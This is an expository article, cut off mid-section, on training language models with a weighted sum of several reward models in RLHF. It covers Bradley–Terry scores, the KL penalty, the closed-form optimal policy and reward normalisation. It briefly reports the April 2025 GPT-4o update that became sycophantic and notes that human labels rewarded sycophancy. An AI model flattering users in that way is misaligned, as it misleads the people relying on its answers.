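# Combining several reward models by weighted sum in language model RLHF

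## What does it mean to train a language model on a weighted sum of rewards?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model so that people, or AI systems standing in for them, prefer its answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect preferences between answers and train a separate reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, they run reinforcement learning (RL), in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers and RL on tasks with checkable results.

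Most developers want a language model's answers to be helpful, harmless, true, and well written. A common approach is to score each quality with its own reward model, multiply each score by a fixed weight, add the results, and run RL on the total. This is called linear scalarization, or a weighted sum.

### How a reward model turns preferences into scores

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer that produces a score instead of text. They train it on comparisons in which a judge, either a person or another language model, preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ for the same prompt. Wu (2025) notes in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* that some rewards come from written rules or tools such as compilers and involve no trained network.

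To get from comparisons to scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model from the statistics of paired comparisons. It converts the gap between two scores into a probability that the judge prefers one answer:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point gap gives 73%, and a two-point gap gives 88%. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the preferred answer, averaged over the data. If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises that answer's score relative to the other's.

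The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would not change its predictions. This makes the zero point arbitrary. Three points from a helpfulness model also need not be worth the same as three points from a harmlessness model. A later section covers the problems this causes.

### The KL penalty and the optimiser

In RL terms the language model is a policy, written π: a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Training raises its average reward, but nearly always with a charge for straying from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before RL began. For a single answer the quantity to maximise is

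$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The logarithm's average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty for that answer is 2.3β.

Early practitioners disagreed about how much this penalty mattered. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind used it to stop the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring reply (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Bai, Jones and colleagues set β to 0.001 for an early Anthropic assistant (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Their divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty under 0.1 points of reward, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

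The optimiser is usually a policy-gradient method. It samples answers, calculates each one's advantage (its score minus a baseline), and shifts probability towards the answers with positive advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice in early RLHF, gets its baseline from an extra network, the value model, which predicts the remaining reward at each point in the answer. PPO also clips each update to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and, as Wu explains, uses their average reward as the baseline. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the baseline is 2, so the best answer is one point above it and the worst is one point below.

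Both algorithms train the policy to score higher on a single scale. A developer who cares about four qualities must therefore combine four judgements into one at some stage before the update.

### Why developers keep the rewards apart

The simplest approach is to have annotators do the combining. They see two answers and choose the one that is better overall, and a single reward model is trained on their choices. People find that question hard. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected overall preferences and labels for specific errors from the same workers, on long answers to factual questions. Their reward model for overall preference agreed with the workers on only 57.2% of pairs, not much better than guessing. A model that compared answers on completeness alone reached 70.9%.

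The overall label also hid a tradeoff. After RL on overall preference, their policy (T5-large, a small model by current standards) made far fewer factual errors but more errors of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. A single rising reward could not have revealed this. A policy they trained on three separate rewards made even fewer factual errors, without the increase in other errors. But it also received its rewards more finely, by sentence or clause, so the improvement can't be attributed to the separation alone.

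Overall labels can also carry preferences that nobody meant to teach. Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, trained reward models for a dozen principles and then fitted weights to reproduce a set of human preferences. Only the sycophancy model got a negative weight, because the answers people had chosen were more sycophantic than the ones they had rejected. A single overall reward would have carried that preference into training. With separate rewards, a developer can set the sycophancy weight to zero without collecting new labels.

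Sometimes the labels contradict each other. In 2022 Bai and colleagues gathered one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harm, for which crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. A reward model trained on either set alone did significantly worse than chance on the other, because replying "I can't answer that" to everything is harmless but unhelpful. Some of the project's early policies tended toward such replies, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

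Bai and colleagues went on to train a single reward model on the mixture, and found that it could learn both lessons. Newer evidence is less comforting. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on the public version of the same Anthropic data. They took six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and trained each on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons, or both, with three random seeds. Then they measured how often each reward model gave the top score to the right answer on standard tests. A selection of the averages:

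| Task | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer refusing dangerous requests | 96% | 0% | 42% |
| Prefer refusing offensive requests | 99% | 19% | 87% |
| Prefer answering safe questions that sound alarming | 6% | 91% | 64% |
| Follow ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard) | 16% | 96% | 94% |
| See through superficially helpful answers (LLMBar, neighbour) | 74% | 23% | 21% |

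The mixed models kept almost all of the helpful models' skill with ordinary instructions, but on dangerous requests they favoured the refusal less than half the time. In the last row they did worse than either specialist. Tanwar and Atanasova summarise the pattern with a "retention" score, which is the mixed model's accuracy on the items that at least one specialist got right. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. The raw accuracies are probably better evidence, because retention is a harsh measure when two specialists with opposite leanings get nearly everything right between them, and guessing at random between two options would retain half.

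They also looked for a cause inside the networks. For each specialist, they identified the 10% of neurons most active on its own data. The helpful and harmless sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons particular to one objective lowered it by roughly a point or less. They then copied activations into the shared neurons from the helpful specialist and, separately, from the harmless one. On harmlessness tasks, the two changes tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions, with an agreement of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. On helpfulness tasks, agreement was close to zero (−0.04), so the evidence for a conflict within the same neurons comes mainly from the harmlessness tasks.

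Mixing the two kinds of data hurts larger reward models less. The largest of the six models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and its mixed version scored 73.2% on held-out comparisons, about a point below the two specialists. The smallest GPT-2 lost between four and six points. Bai and colleagues saw the same trend in 2022. When they raised the weight on harmlessness in the training loss from one to ten, a 13-million-parameter reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while a 52-billion-parameter one lost 1.5%. Interference may well be a minor problem in very large reward models. Even then, separate reward models would have an advantage, because training on a mixture fixes the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness, and a developer who wants a different tradeoff has to change the data or the loss and train the reward model again.

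### From multi-objective optimisation to early RLHF

Long before language models, engineers and economists used weighted sums to turn a problem with several objectives into a single-objective problem that an ordinary optimiser can solve. According to Williams, much of the earlier work on multi-objective RL was in robotics and game playing, where researchers tried weighted sums, minimum thresholds, and methods that search for the best trade-offs directly. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes the weighted sum, with a separate training run for each setting of the weights, as the standard approach.

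RLHF adopted the weighted sum gradually. In 2022, Bai and colleagues kept separate labels but trained only one reward model, so they set the balance through the proportions of the data and the weighting of the loss. In the same year, Glaese and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model for their dialogue agent, Sparrow. One predicted which reply people would prefer, and the other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken any of 23 rules, such as the rule against offering financial advice. The two had different output ranges, so the team rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation before adding them, in effect giving them equal weight. Training on preference alone had made Sparrow's replies more popular but had also made it break the rules more often, and adding the rule reward reduced the violations.

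Wu and colleagues made the weights explicit in 2023: 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

### The combined objective

With one score per answer from each reward model, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\right]$$

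Here x is a prompt from the training set D, and y is an answer that the policy π writes to it. There are K reward models. The score from the kth model is r_k(x, y), and its weight w_k is zero or more. The symbol 𝔼 means an average, over prompts and the policy's answers in the first term and over prompts in the second. D_KL is the policy's divergence from the reference policy, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence. Many authors scale the weights to sum to one. Those of Wu and colleagues sum to 1.1, which is harmless because multiplying every weight by the same factor has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by that factor.

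Suppose a user asks how to exceed the labelled dose of a painkiller. A full answer scores +2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores −1 and +2. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the full answer totals 1.1 and the refusal −0.1. Swapping the weights gives the full answer −0.1 and the refusal 1.1. The optimiser receives only these totals. Once a developer has fixed the weights, the sum is a single reward function, and training on it is ordinary RL. Williams concedes that in theory the decomposition gains nothing over a single well-chosen reward. In practice, separate rewards are easier to specify than a combined one, and the developer can change their weights.

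That control works, at least on a small scale. Wu and colleagues held two weights fixed and raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4. Average answer length fell by nearly a third. The share of clauses that passed the relevance model rose from 42.5% to 63.7%, while the share of sentences that passed the factuality model fell from 86.0% to 76.0%. A weakness is that these scores come from the same reward models used in training, but the team also read 30 examples by hand and found the expected pattern in 24. Separate scores also let them see the rewards compete during training. Relevance rose sharply at first while completeness fell, and both trends reversed after about 250 steps. The extra reward models added about 1% to training time.

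OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the choice of reward signals and their relative weighting shapes how a model behaves after training. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became markedly sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI, the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish the weights or the formula, so the case is evidence that the balance of rewards matters, but it does not show that the company used a plain weighted sum.

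### Dominance, the Pareto front and convexity

The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the first term of J depends on the policy only through its average score on each of the K rewards. These K averages are the policy's coordinates in a space with one axis per reward.

One policy *dominates* another if its average is at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The *achievable set* is the collection of all points that some permitted policy attains, where "permitted" might mean any policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The *Pareto front*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, consists of the achievable points at which no reward can go up without another going down. A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. When the aim is to maximise rewards, the front of a convex achievable set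 is straight or bulges outward, away from the origin. (Readers who think of the front as the graph of a function would call that shape concave, a frequent source of confusion.)

Suppose we plot policies with average helpfulness on the horizontal axis and average harmlessness on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 10. An eager policy sits at (9, 2) and a cautious one at (2, 9), so the straight line between them has its midpoint at (5.5, 5.5). If a third policy reaches (7, 7), it lies beyond the line and the Pareto front bulges outward. It would dominate a policy at (6, 6), which is worse on both axes. Now suppose instead that the best available compromise is (4, 4). Neither extreme dominates it, because each is worse on one axis, so it belongs to the front even though it lies inside the line. This dent is a non-convex region of the front, and weighted sums have trouble with such regions for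 reasons explained later.

Nobody sees the whole achievable set of a real language model. Glaese and colleagues plotted their models by how often people preferred the replies and how often the model broke a rule under attack, but the Pareto frontier they presented compares only the handful of systems they had built. Rame and colleagues note that a better starting model, algorithm or dataset could push the frontier outward, so the true frontier is unknown, and a measured one holds only for the training procedure that produced it.

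## What policy does a given set of weights produce?

For any fixed weights and any positive β, exactly one policy maximises the combined objective J, and it has a simple formula. Write R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … for an answer's weighted total. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \cdots}{\beta}\right)$$

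where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer starts from its probability under the reference policy, and its weighted total then scales that probability up or down. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call this exponential tilting. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats it as a generalised Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential term in the role of the evidence.

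### Deriving the optimum

No term in J links one prompt to another, so it is enough to solve the problem for a single prompt x. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that needs only one fact: KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Taking logarithms of the formula above and rearranging gives

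$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now take any policy π and substitute this expression for R into its objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is a penalty for differing from π*, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers, setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero. The result is much older than RLHF. Dymetman traces it through statistical physics and control theory, and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

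### What cancels and what matters

The formula is easiest to use as a statement about odds. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, Z(x) drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y'|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)-R(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

The policy depends on the weights only through the ratios w₁/β, w₂/β and so on, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. The KL penalty makes the overall size of the weights matter, relative to β. Without it, only the ratios between the weights would matter, as *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes for a weighted sum of two objectives.

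A constant that depends only on the prompt also cancels. The zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary and, as Wang and colleagues note, can differ from prompt to prompt, but it therefore doesn't affect the policy produced by a weighted sum, however many reward models contribute. A change of scale does not cancel, because doubling all of one model's scores is equivalent to doubling its weight.

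If two answers to a prompt have the same weighted sum of rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. For example, if the reference policy produces one answer 99 times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A full answer, A, scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. A partial answer, B, scores 0.4 on both. A refusal, C, scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 0.2.

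With a weight of 0.65 on helpfulness and 0.35 on harmlessness, the totals are 0.65 for A, 0.65 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.4 for B, and 0.35 for C. Dividing by β gives 3.25, 2 and 1.75. The exponentials are 25.79, 7.39 and 5.75, which sum to 38.93. The reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel, and dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15. Average helpfulness is then 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.74, and average harmlessness is 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.22 (0.738 and 0.224 before rounding).

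The same steps give the other rows:

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.65, 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 0.65, 0.35 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
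| 0.65, 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

Shifting the weights by 0.15 toward helpfulness raises helpfulness by 0.26 and cuts harmlessness by more than half. The next shift, of 0.35, raises helpfulness by only 0.23. Even with no weight on harmlessness, the policy refuses about 0.6% of the time, because the KL penalty keeps it from ruling out any answer completely.

The last two rows differ from the second only in β, but they produce very different compromises. In this example, β affects both how far the policy moves from the reference and in which direction. When β is large, the policy stays near the reference, whose averages are 0.47 and 0.47. As β shrinks, probability concentrates on the answer with the highest total, here the full answer, and harmlessness falls from 0.42 to 0.07 with the weights unchanged. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that, for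 a single reward, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference never falls as 1/β grows, and that it grows at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the reward under the current policy. This also applies here because the weighted total is a single reward.

In practice β is often small enough for this to matter a great deal. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings specify an optimum concentrated in one place, so a loss of variety is what the objective asks for and not a failure of the optimiser. At β = 0.001, GX-Chen and colleagues observe, there is effectively a single solution. Bai and colleagues used that value in 2022. A difference of just 0.01 in the weighted total then multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In that regime the choice of when to stop training probably does more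 than the penalty to determine where the policy ends up. (With no KL penalty at all, the weights can act as a switch between answers, which a later section takes up.)

### How average rewards respond to a change in weight

A developer who nudges one weight would like to know what will happen to every average reward. The formula for the optimum answers this too. The logarithm of π*(y|x) is the logarithm of the reference probability, plus the weighted total over β, minus log Z(x). The derivative of log Z(x) with respect to wⱼ is the policy's average rⱼ divided by β, so

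$$\frac{\partial \log \pi^*(y|x)}{\partial w_j} = \frac{r_j(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_j]}{\beta}$$

Raising wⱼ makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average on rⱼ, and less likely if it scores below. To get the effect on average rᵢ, multiply this by rᵢ(x, y) and average over answers. The result is a covariance:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_i]}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r_i, r_j)}{\beta}$$

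The covariance here is between two rewards across the current policy's answers to the same prompt. With many prompts, the effect is the average of these covariances. Two reward models that both give high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones may look strongly correlated in a pooled dataset but have no covariance within prompts.

Other work uses closely related formulas. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same derivative to errors in a reward model, using the covariance between the true reward and the error. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives an exact formula for changes too large for a derivative. When a policy is tilted by one reward, the gain in another reward equals the covariance, under the starting policy, between that other reward and the factor by which the tilt multiplies each answer's probability.

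In the three-answer example at equal weights, helpfulness has a variance of 0.194 and a covariance with harmlessness of −0.190. Raising the helpfulness weight by 0.01 therefore adds 0.194 × 0.01/0.2, or about 0.0097, to average helpfulness, and lowering the harmlessness weight by 0.01 adds another 0.0095. Doing both adds about 0.019, which recomputing the optimum at weights of 0.51 and 0.49 confirms. When all the weight is on helpfulness, the policy almost always gives the full answer, so little variance remains and the same small shift would have about a tenth of the effect. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) derives a matching result for two rewards: the optimum moves along the Pareto front at a speed proportional to the variance of r₁ − r₂, divided by β.

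Most developers keep the weights summing to one, so raising w₁ means lowering w₂ by the same amount. The effect on average r₁, per unit of weight moved, is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)}{\beta}$$

This is negative whenever the covariance exceeds the variance of r₁. In that case, moving weight from r₂ to r₁ *lowers* average r₁.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The good answer scores 1 on r₁ and 3 on r₂, the bad answer scores 0 on both, and β is 1. The covariance of r₁ and r₂ is then three times the variance of r₁. At equal weights, the good answer's total is 2 and its probability is 88%. With weights of 0.6 on r₁ and 0.4 on r₂, its total is 1.8 and its probability is 86%. With all the weight on r₁, its total is 1 and its probability is 73%. Average r₁ equals the good answer's probability in this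 example, so it is lowest when r₁ has all the weight.

Both rewards favour the same answer, but r₂ favours it three times as strongly, so taking weight from r₂ weakens the combined reward relative to the KL penalty. The final policy is still optimal for its weights, because its smaller divergence makes up for the lower average r₁. The drop in average r₁ would disappear if the policies were compared at equal divergence. It can occur only if r₂ has a larger standard deviation than r₁, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. A developer who wants more of r₁ can avoid the problem by raising w₁ and leaving w₂ unchanged. At the exact optimum, this can't reduce average r₁, because a variance is never negative.

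### Weights are exchange rates

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) warns that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may choose weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and get a policy that behaves differently from what they intended. In the three-answer example with β = 0.2, those weights make the full answer about 12 times as likely as the refusal, and the average rewards are 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.12 for harmlessness.

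The weights set a rate of exchange between the rewards. With weights of 0.65 on helpfulness and 0.35 on harmlessness, a gain of 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54 points of helpfulness offsets a loss of one point of harmlessness. The sum does not impose a minimum acceptable score on either quality. Wang and colleagues give an example with equal weights. One response beats a reference answer with 90% probability on each of two qualities. Another does so with 45% probability on the first quality and 99% on the second. Their Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total, so training leaves the odds between them unchanged, although most people who wanted both qualities would choose the first response.

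Where the front is smooth, the exchange rate also determines its slope at the optimum, which must be −w₁/w₂. This is because the optimum has the highest weighted total among policies with the same divergence from the reference, so no small move along the front can improve on it. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of engineering design, describes the weighted sum as a way of tracing a front by its slope. A developer who sets the weights chooses the slope, but where it occurs on the front depends on which answers are possible and how likely the reference policy was to write them.

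The same weights can produce a very different policy if the reference policy changes. Suppose the three answers start with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead of one third each. With equal weights, average helpfulness then rises from 0.48 to 0.86, and average harmlessness falls from 0.48 to 0.13. The developer would have to cut the helpfulness weight to 0.29 to make the full answer and the refusal equally likely.

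*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that when the weights sum to one, the optimal policy is a weighted geometric average of the single-reward policies: each is raised to the power of its weight, and their product is rescaled. With equal weights, this differs from behaving half the time like a model trained for helpfulness and half the time like one trained for harmlessness. In the example, each single-reward policy gives the partial answer a probability of about 5%, so alternating between them would also give about 5%. The geometric average gives it 23%, because each policy gives the other's most likely answer an even lower probability than it gives the partial answer.

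Engineers had the same difficulty with weights long ago. In *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, Marler and Arora found fundamental deficiencies in using weights to state preferences before seeing the results.

### How real training departs from the optimum

The formula describes a policy that can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently and is trained until it can't improve further. A real language model shares its parameters across prompts, and its optimiser uses samples and runs for a limited number of steps. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that PPO- and GRPO-style methods optimise surrogates that only approximate the KL-penalised objective.

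The penalty is a common source of error. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible answers, so training code estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two popular estimators, each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss. Both estimate the divergence correctly on average, but training uses the gradient. Of the four combinations, only subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average in on-policy training. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so in expectation it penalises nothing, whatever the value of β. In the paper's experiments training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, this version was unstable for several values of β. The arrangement that GRPO popularised, with the other estimator in the loss, trained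 stably but also has a biased gradient, so a developer using it can't assume that the stated β is the one in the formula.

GRPO departs from the formula in another way, because the standard version divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where the algorithm settles if groups are large and clipping plays no part:

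$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{1 - \dfrac{R(x,y) - \bar{R}}{\beta\sigma}}$$

Here R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the weighted total under the trained policy. The formula no longer contains an exponential, and the effective penalty strength is βσ instead of β. Doubling every weight also doubles σ and leaves the policy unchanged, so it is no longer equivalent to halving β.

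The difference can be large. If the only answers are the full answer and the refusal, equally likely at the start, and β = 0.2, the exact optimum makes the full answer 82% likely at a helpfulness weight of 0.65 and 52% likely at 0.51. Vojnovic and Yun's solution for two answers gives 99% in both cases, because it depends on which total is higher and not on the size of the gap. They show that removing the division by σ and correcting the penalty's gradient restores the exponential form. A later section covers the further questions about correlated rewards that arise when GRPO variants normalise several rewards separately.

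Optimizing a correct objective can still produce a poor policy when the model cannot represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with toy bigram models, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. At β = 0.02, the trained policy produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time but had collapsed onto a few of them. Its total variation distance from the target distribution (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap) averaged 0.70, although another policy in the same family had a distance of only 0.36. Large language models are far more flexible, so the size of this effect may not carry over, but it is a reason to doubt that lowering β always brings a trained policy closer to the target. Kim and colleagues accept that the exact optimum is generally unavailable in fine-tuning, and measure their policies against the best that the training procedure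 can achieve.

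## Why must reward scales be made comparable, and how is it done?

Doubling a reward model's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight, so a weight of 0.5 means little unless the developer knows how widely that model's scores vary. How widely they vary is largely an arbitrary result of training.

### Why raw scores share no unit

As Wang and colleagues point out, the gap between two answers' Bradley–Terry scores is the log-odds that the judge prefers one to the other, so the scores come close to having a unit. But those odds are specific to one group of judges answering one question. If annotators agree 99% of the time about which of two answers is more dangerous, and 60% of the time about which is better written, well-fitted reward models will separate the pairs by 4.6 points for danger and 0.4 points for writing. The gap reflects how much annotators agree, which is a poor guide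 to how much a developer should care about the difference. Careless labelling also shrinks the gap. If annotators pick the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, the fitted gap on even the clearest pair is only 2.2 points.

Longer training can also enlarge a reward model's scale without changing any rankings. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, it can still lower its loss by widening the gaps between its scores. For example, increasing a gap from one point to two cuts the loss on that pair from 0.31 to 0.13.

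Changes to the loss have similar effects. Some developers widen the gaps by adding a margin, so that the preferred answer has to win by a set number of points. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical question-answering system from Alibaba whose correctness model has an extra loss term for ties, because experts saw no significant difference in up to half of the pairs. The term is meant to regularise the gap between tied answers, but the formula as printed gets smaller as the gap widens, so it would push tied answers apart.

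Rule-based rewards have yet another scale. A check that returns 0 or 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, and if 98% of answers pass, the standard deviation is 0.14. Xu and colleagues warn that when a developer adds such checks directly to reward model scores, the component with the largest numerical range can mask the others.

The spread of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy and the prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the variance of a model's scores over a given policy's answers to a given prompt. They show that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. They also prove that low variance makes learning slow, however accurate the reward model is. Their lower bound on the time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows with the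 inverse cube root of the average variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold.

### Effective weight

A reward's *effective weight* is its stated weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. If two uncorrelated rewards have equal stated weights and standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, their effective weights are in a ratio of 8 to 1.

The variances of uncorrelated rewards add, so if each reward has a weight of one, the sum has a variance of 16 + 0.25 = 16.25. The second reward contributes 0.25 of that, or 1/65. If both rewards are normally distributed, the sum ranks two answers in the same order as the first reward 96% of the time, but in the same order as the second only 54% of the time, barely above chance. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives a similar example with three rewards, where one contributes 14.17 of a total variance of 15.55, or 91%.

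The effect on the optimal policy is just as lopsided. With weights of 0.5 each and β = 1, an improvement of one standard deviation on the first reward multiplies an answer's odds by e², or about 7.4, while the same improvement on the second multiplies them by only 1.3. To give the two rewards equal influence using the raw scores, a developer needs weights of 1/9 and 8/9.

Effective weights leave out correlation, which can matter more than the weights themselves. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely the advantage in GRPO tracks each reward when groups are large and every weight is one:

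$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i\, \sigma}$$

Here A is the advantage, σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, and σ is that of the total. In the example, the correlations are 0.99 and 0.12. If the two rewards instead have a mild negative correlation of −0.2, their covariance is −0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = −0.4, and the numerator for the second reward becomes 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. Training on the sum then initially lowers the second reward, even though both rewards have the same positive weight. In this example, this happens whenever the correlation between the rewards is below −0.125.

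### Offset and scale

Most normalisations subtract one number from a score and divide by another. In a plain weighted sum, the subtraction doesn't change the optimal policy, because constants cancel. This includes the subtraction in the earlier methods listed in *MPO* (2025) that subtract the lowest score for each prompt.

The division changes the policy only in the way that changing the weights would. If a developer divides the two example rewards by 4 and 0.5 and weights them equally, the trade-off between them is the same as with raw scores weighted 1/9 and 8/9. Any trade-off that a fixed linear normalisation can reach is therefore also available with raw scores. The advantage of normalising is that a weight of 0.5 means roughly the same thing for every reward model, including retrained versions.

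Dividing also changes the size of the total reward relative to the KL penalty. With weights of one, the standard deviation of the example's sum falls from 4.03 to 1.41, so keeping the old β makes the penalty nearly three times as strong relative to the reward.

The offset matters when a developer clips the scores or passes them through a curve. The sigmoid function, the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula, turns scores of 0 and 1 into 0.50 and 0.73. Adding 4 to both scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, but the sigmoid now gives 0.982 and 0.993, so the gap between the answers shrinks to about a twentieth of its former size. Wang and colleagues note that every non-linear transformation is sensitive to this arbitrary constant. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared sigmoid-like curves with and without first subtracting the score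 of a reference answer, and found that subtracting it consistently led to higher win rates.

### Normalising with fixed statistics

Suppose the reference policy writes five answers to a prompt, and the reward model gives one of them an anomalous score of 13. The common transformations treat the same scores very differently:

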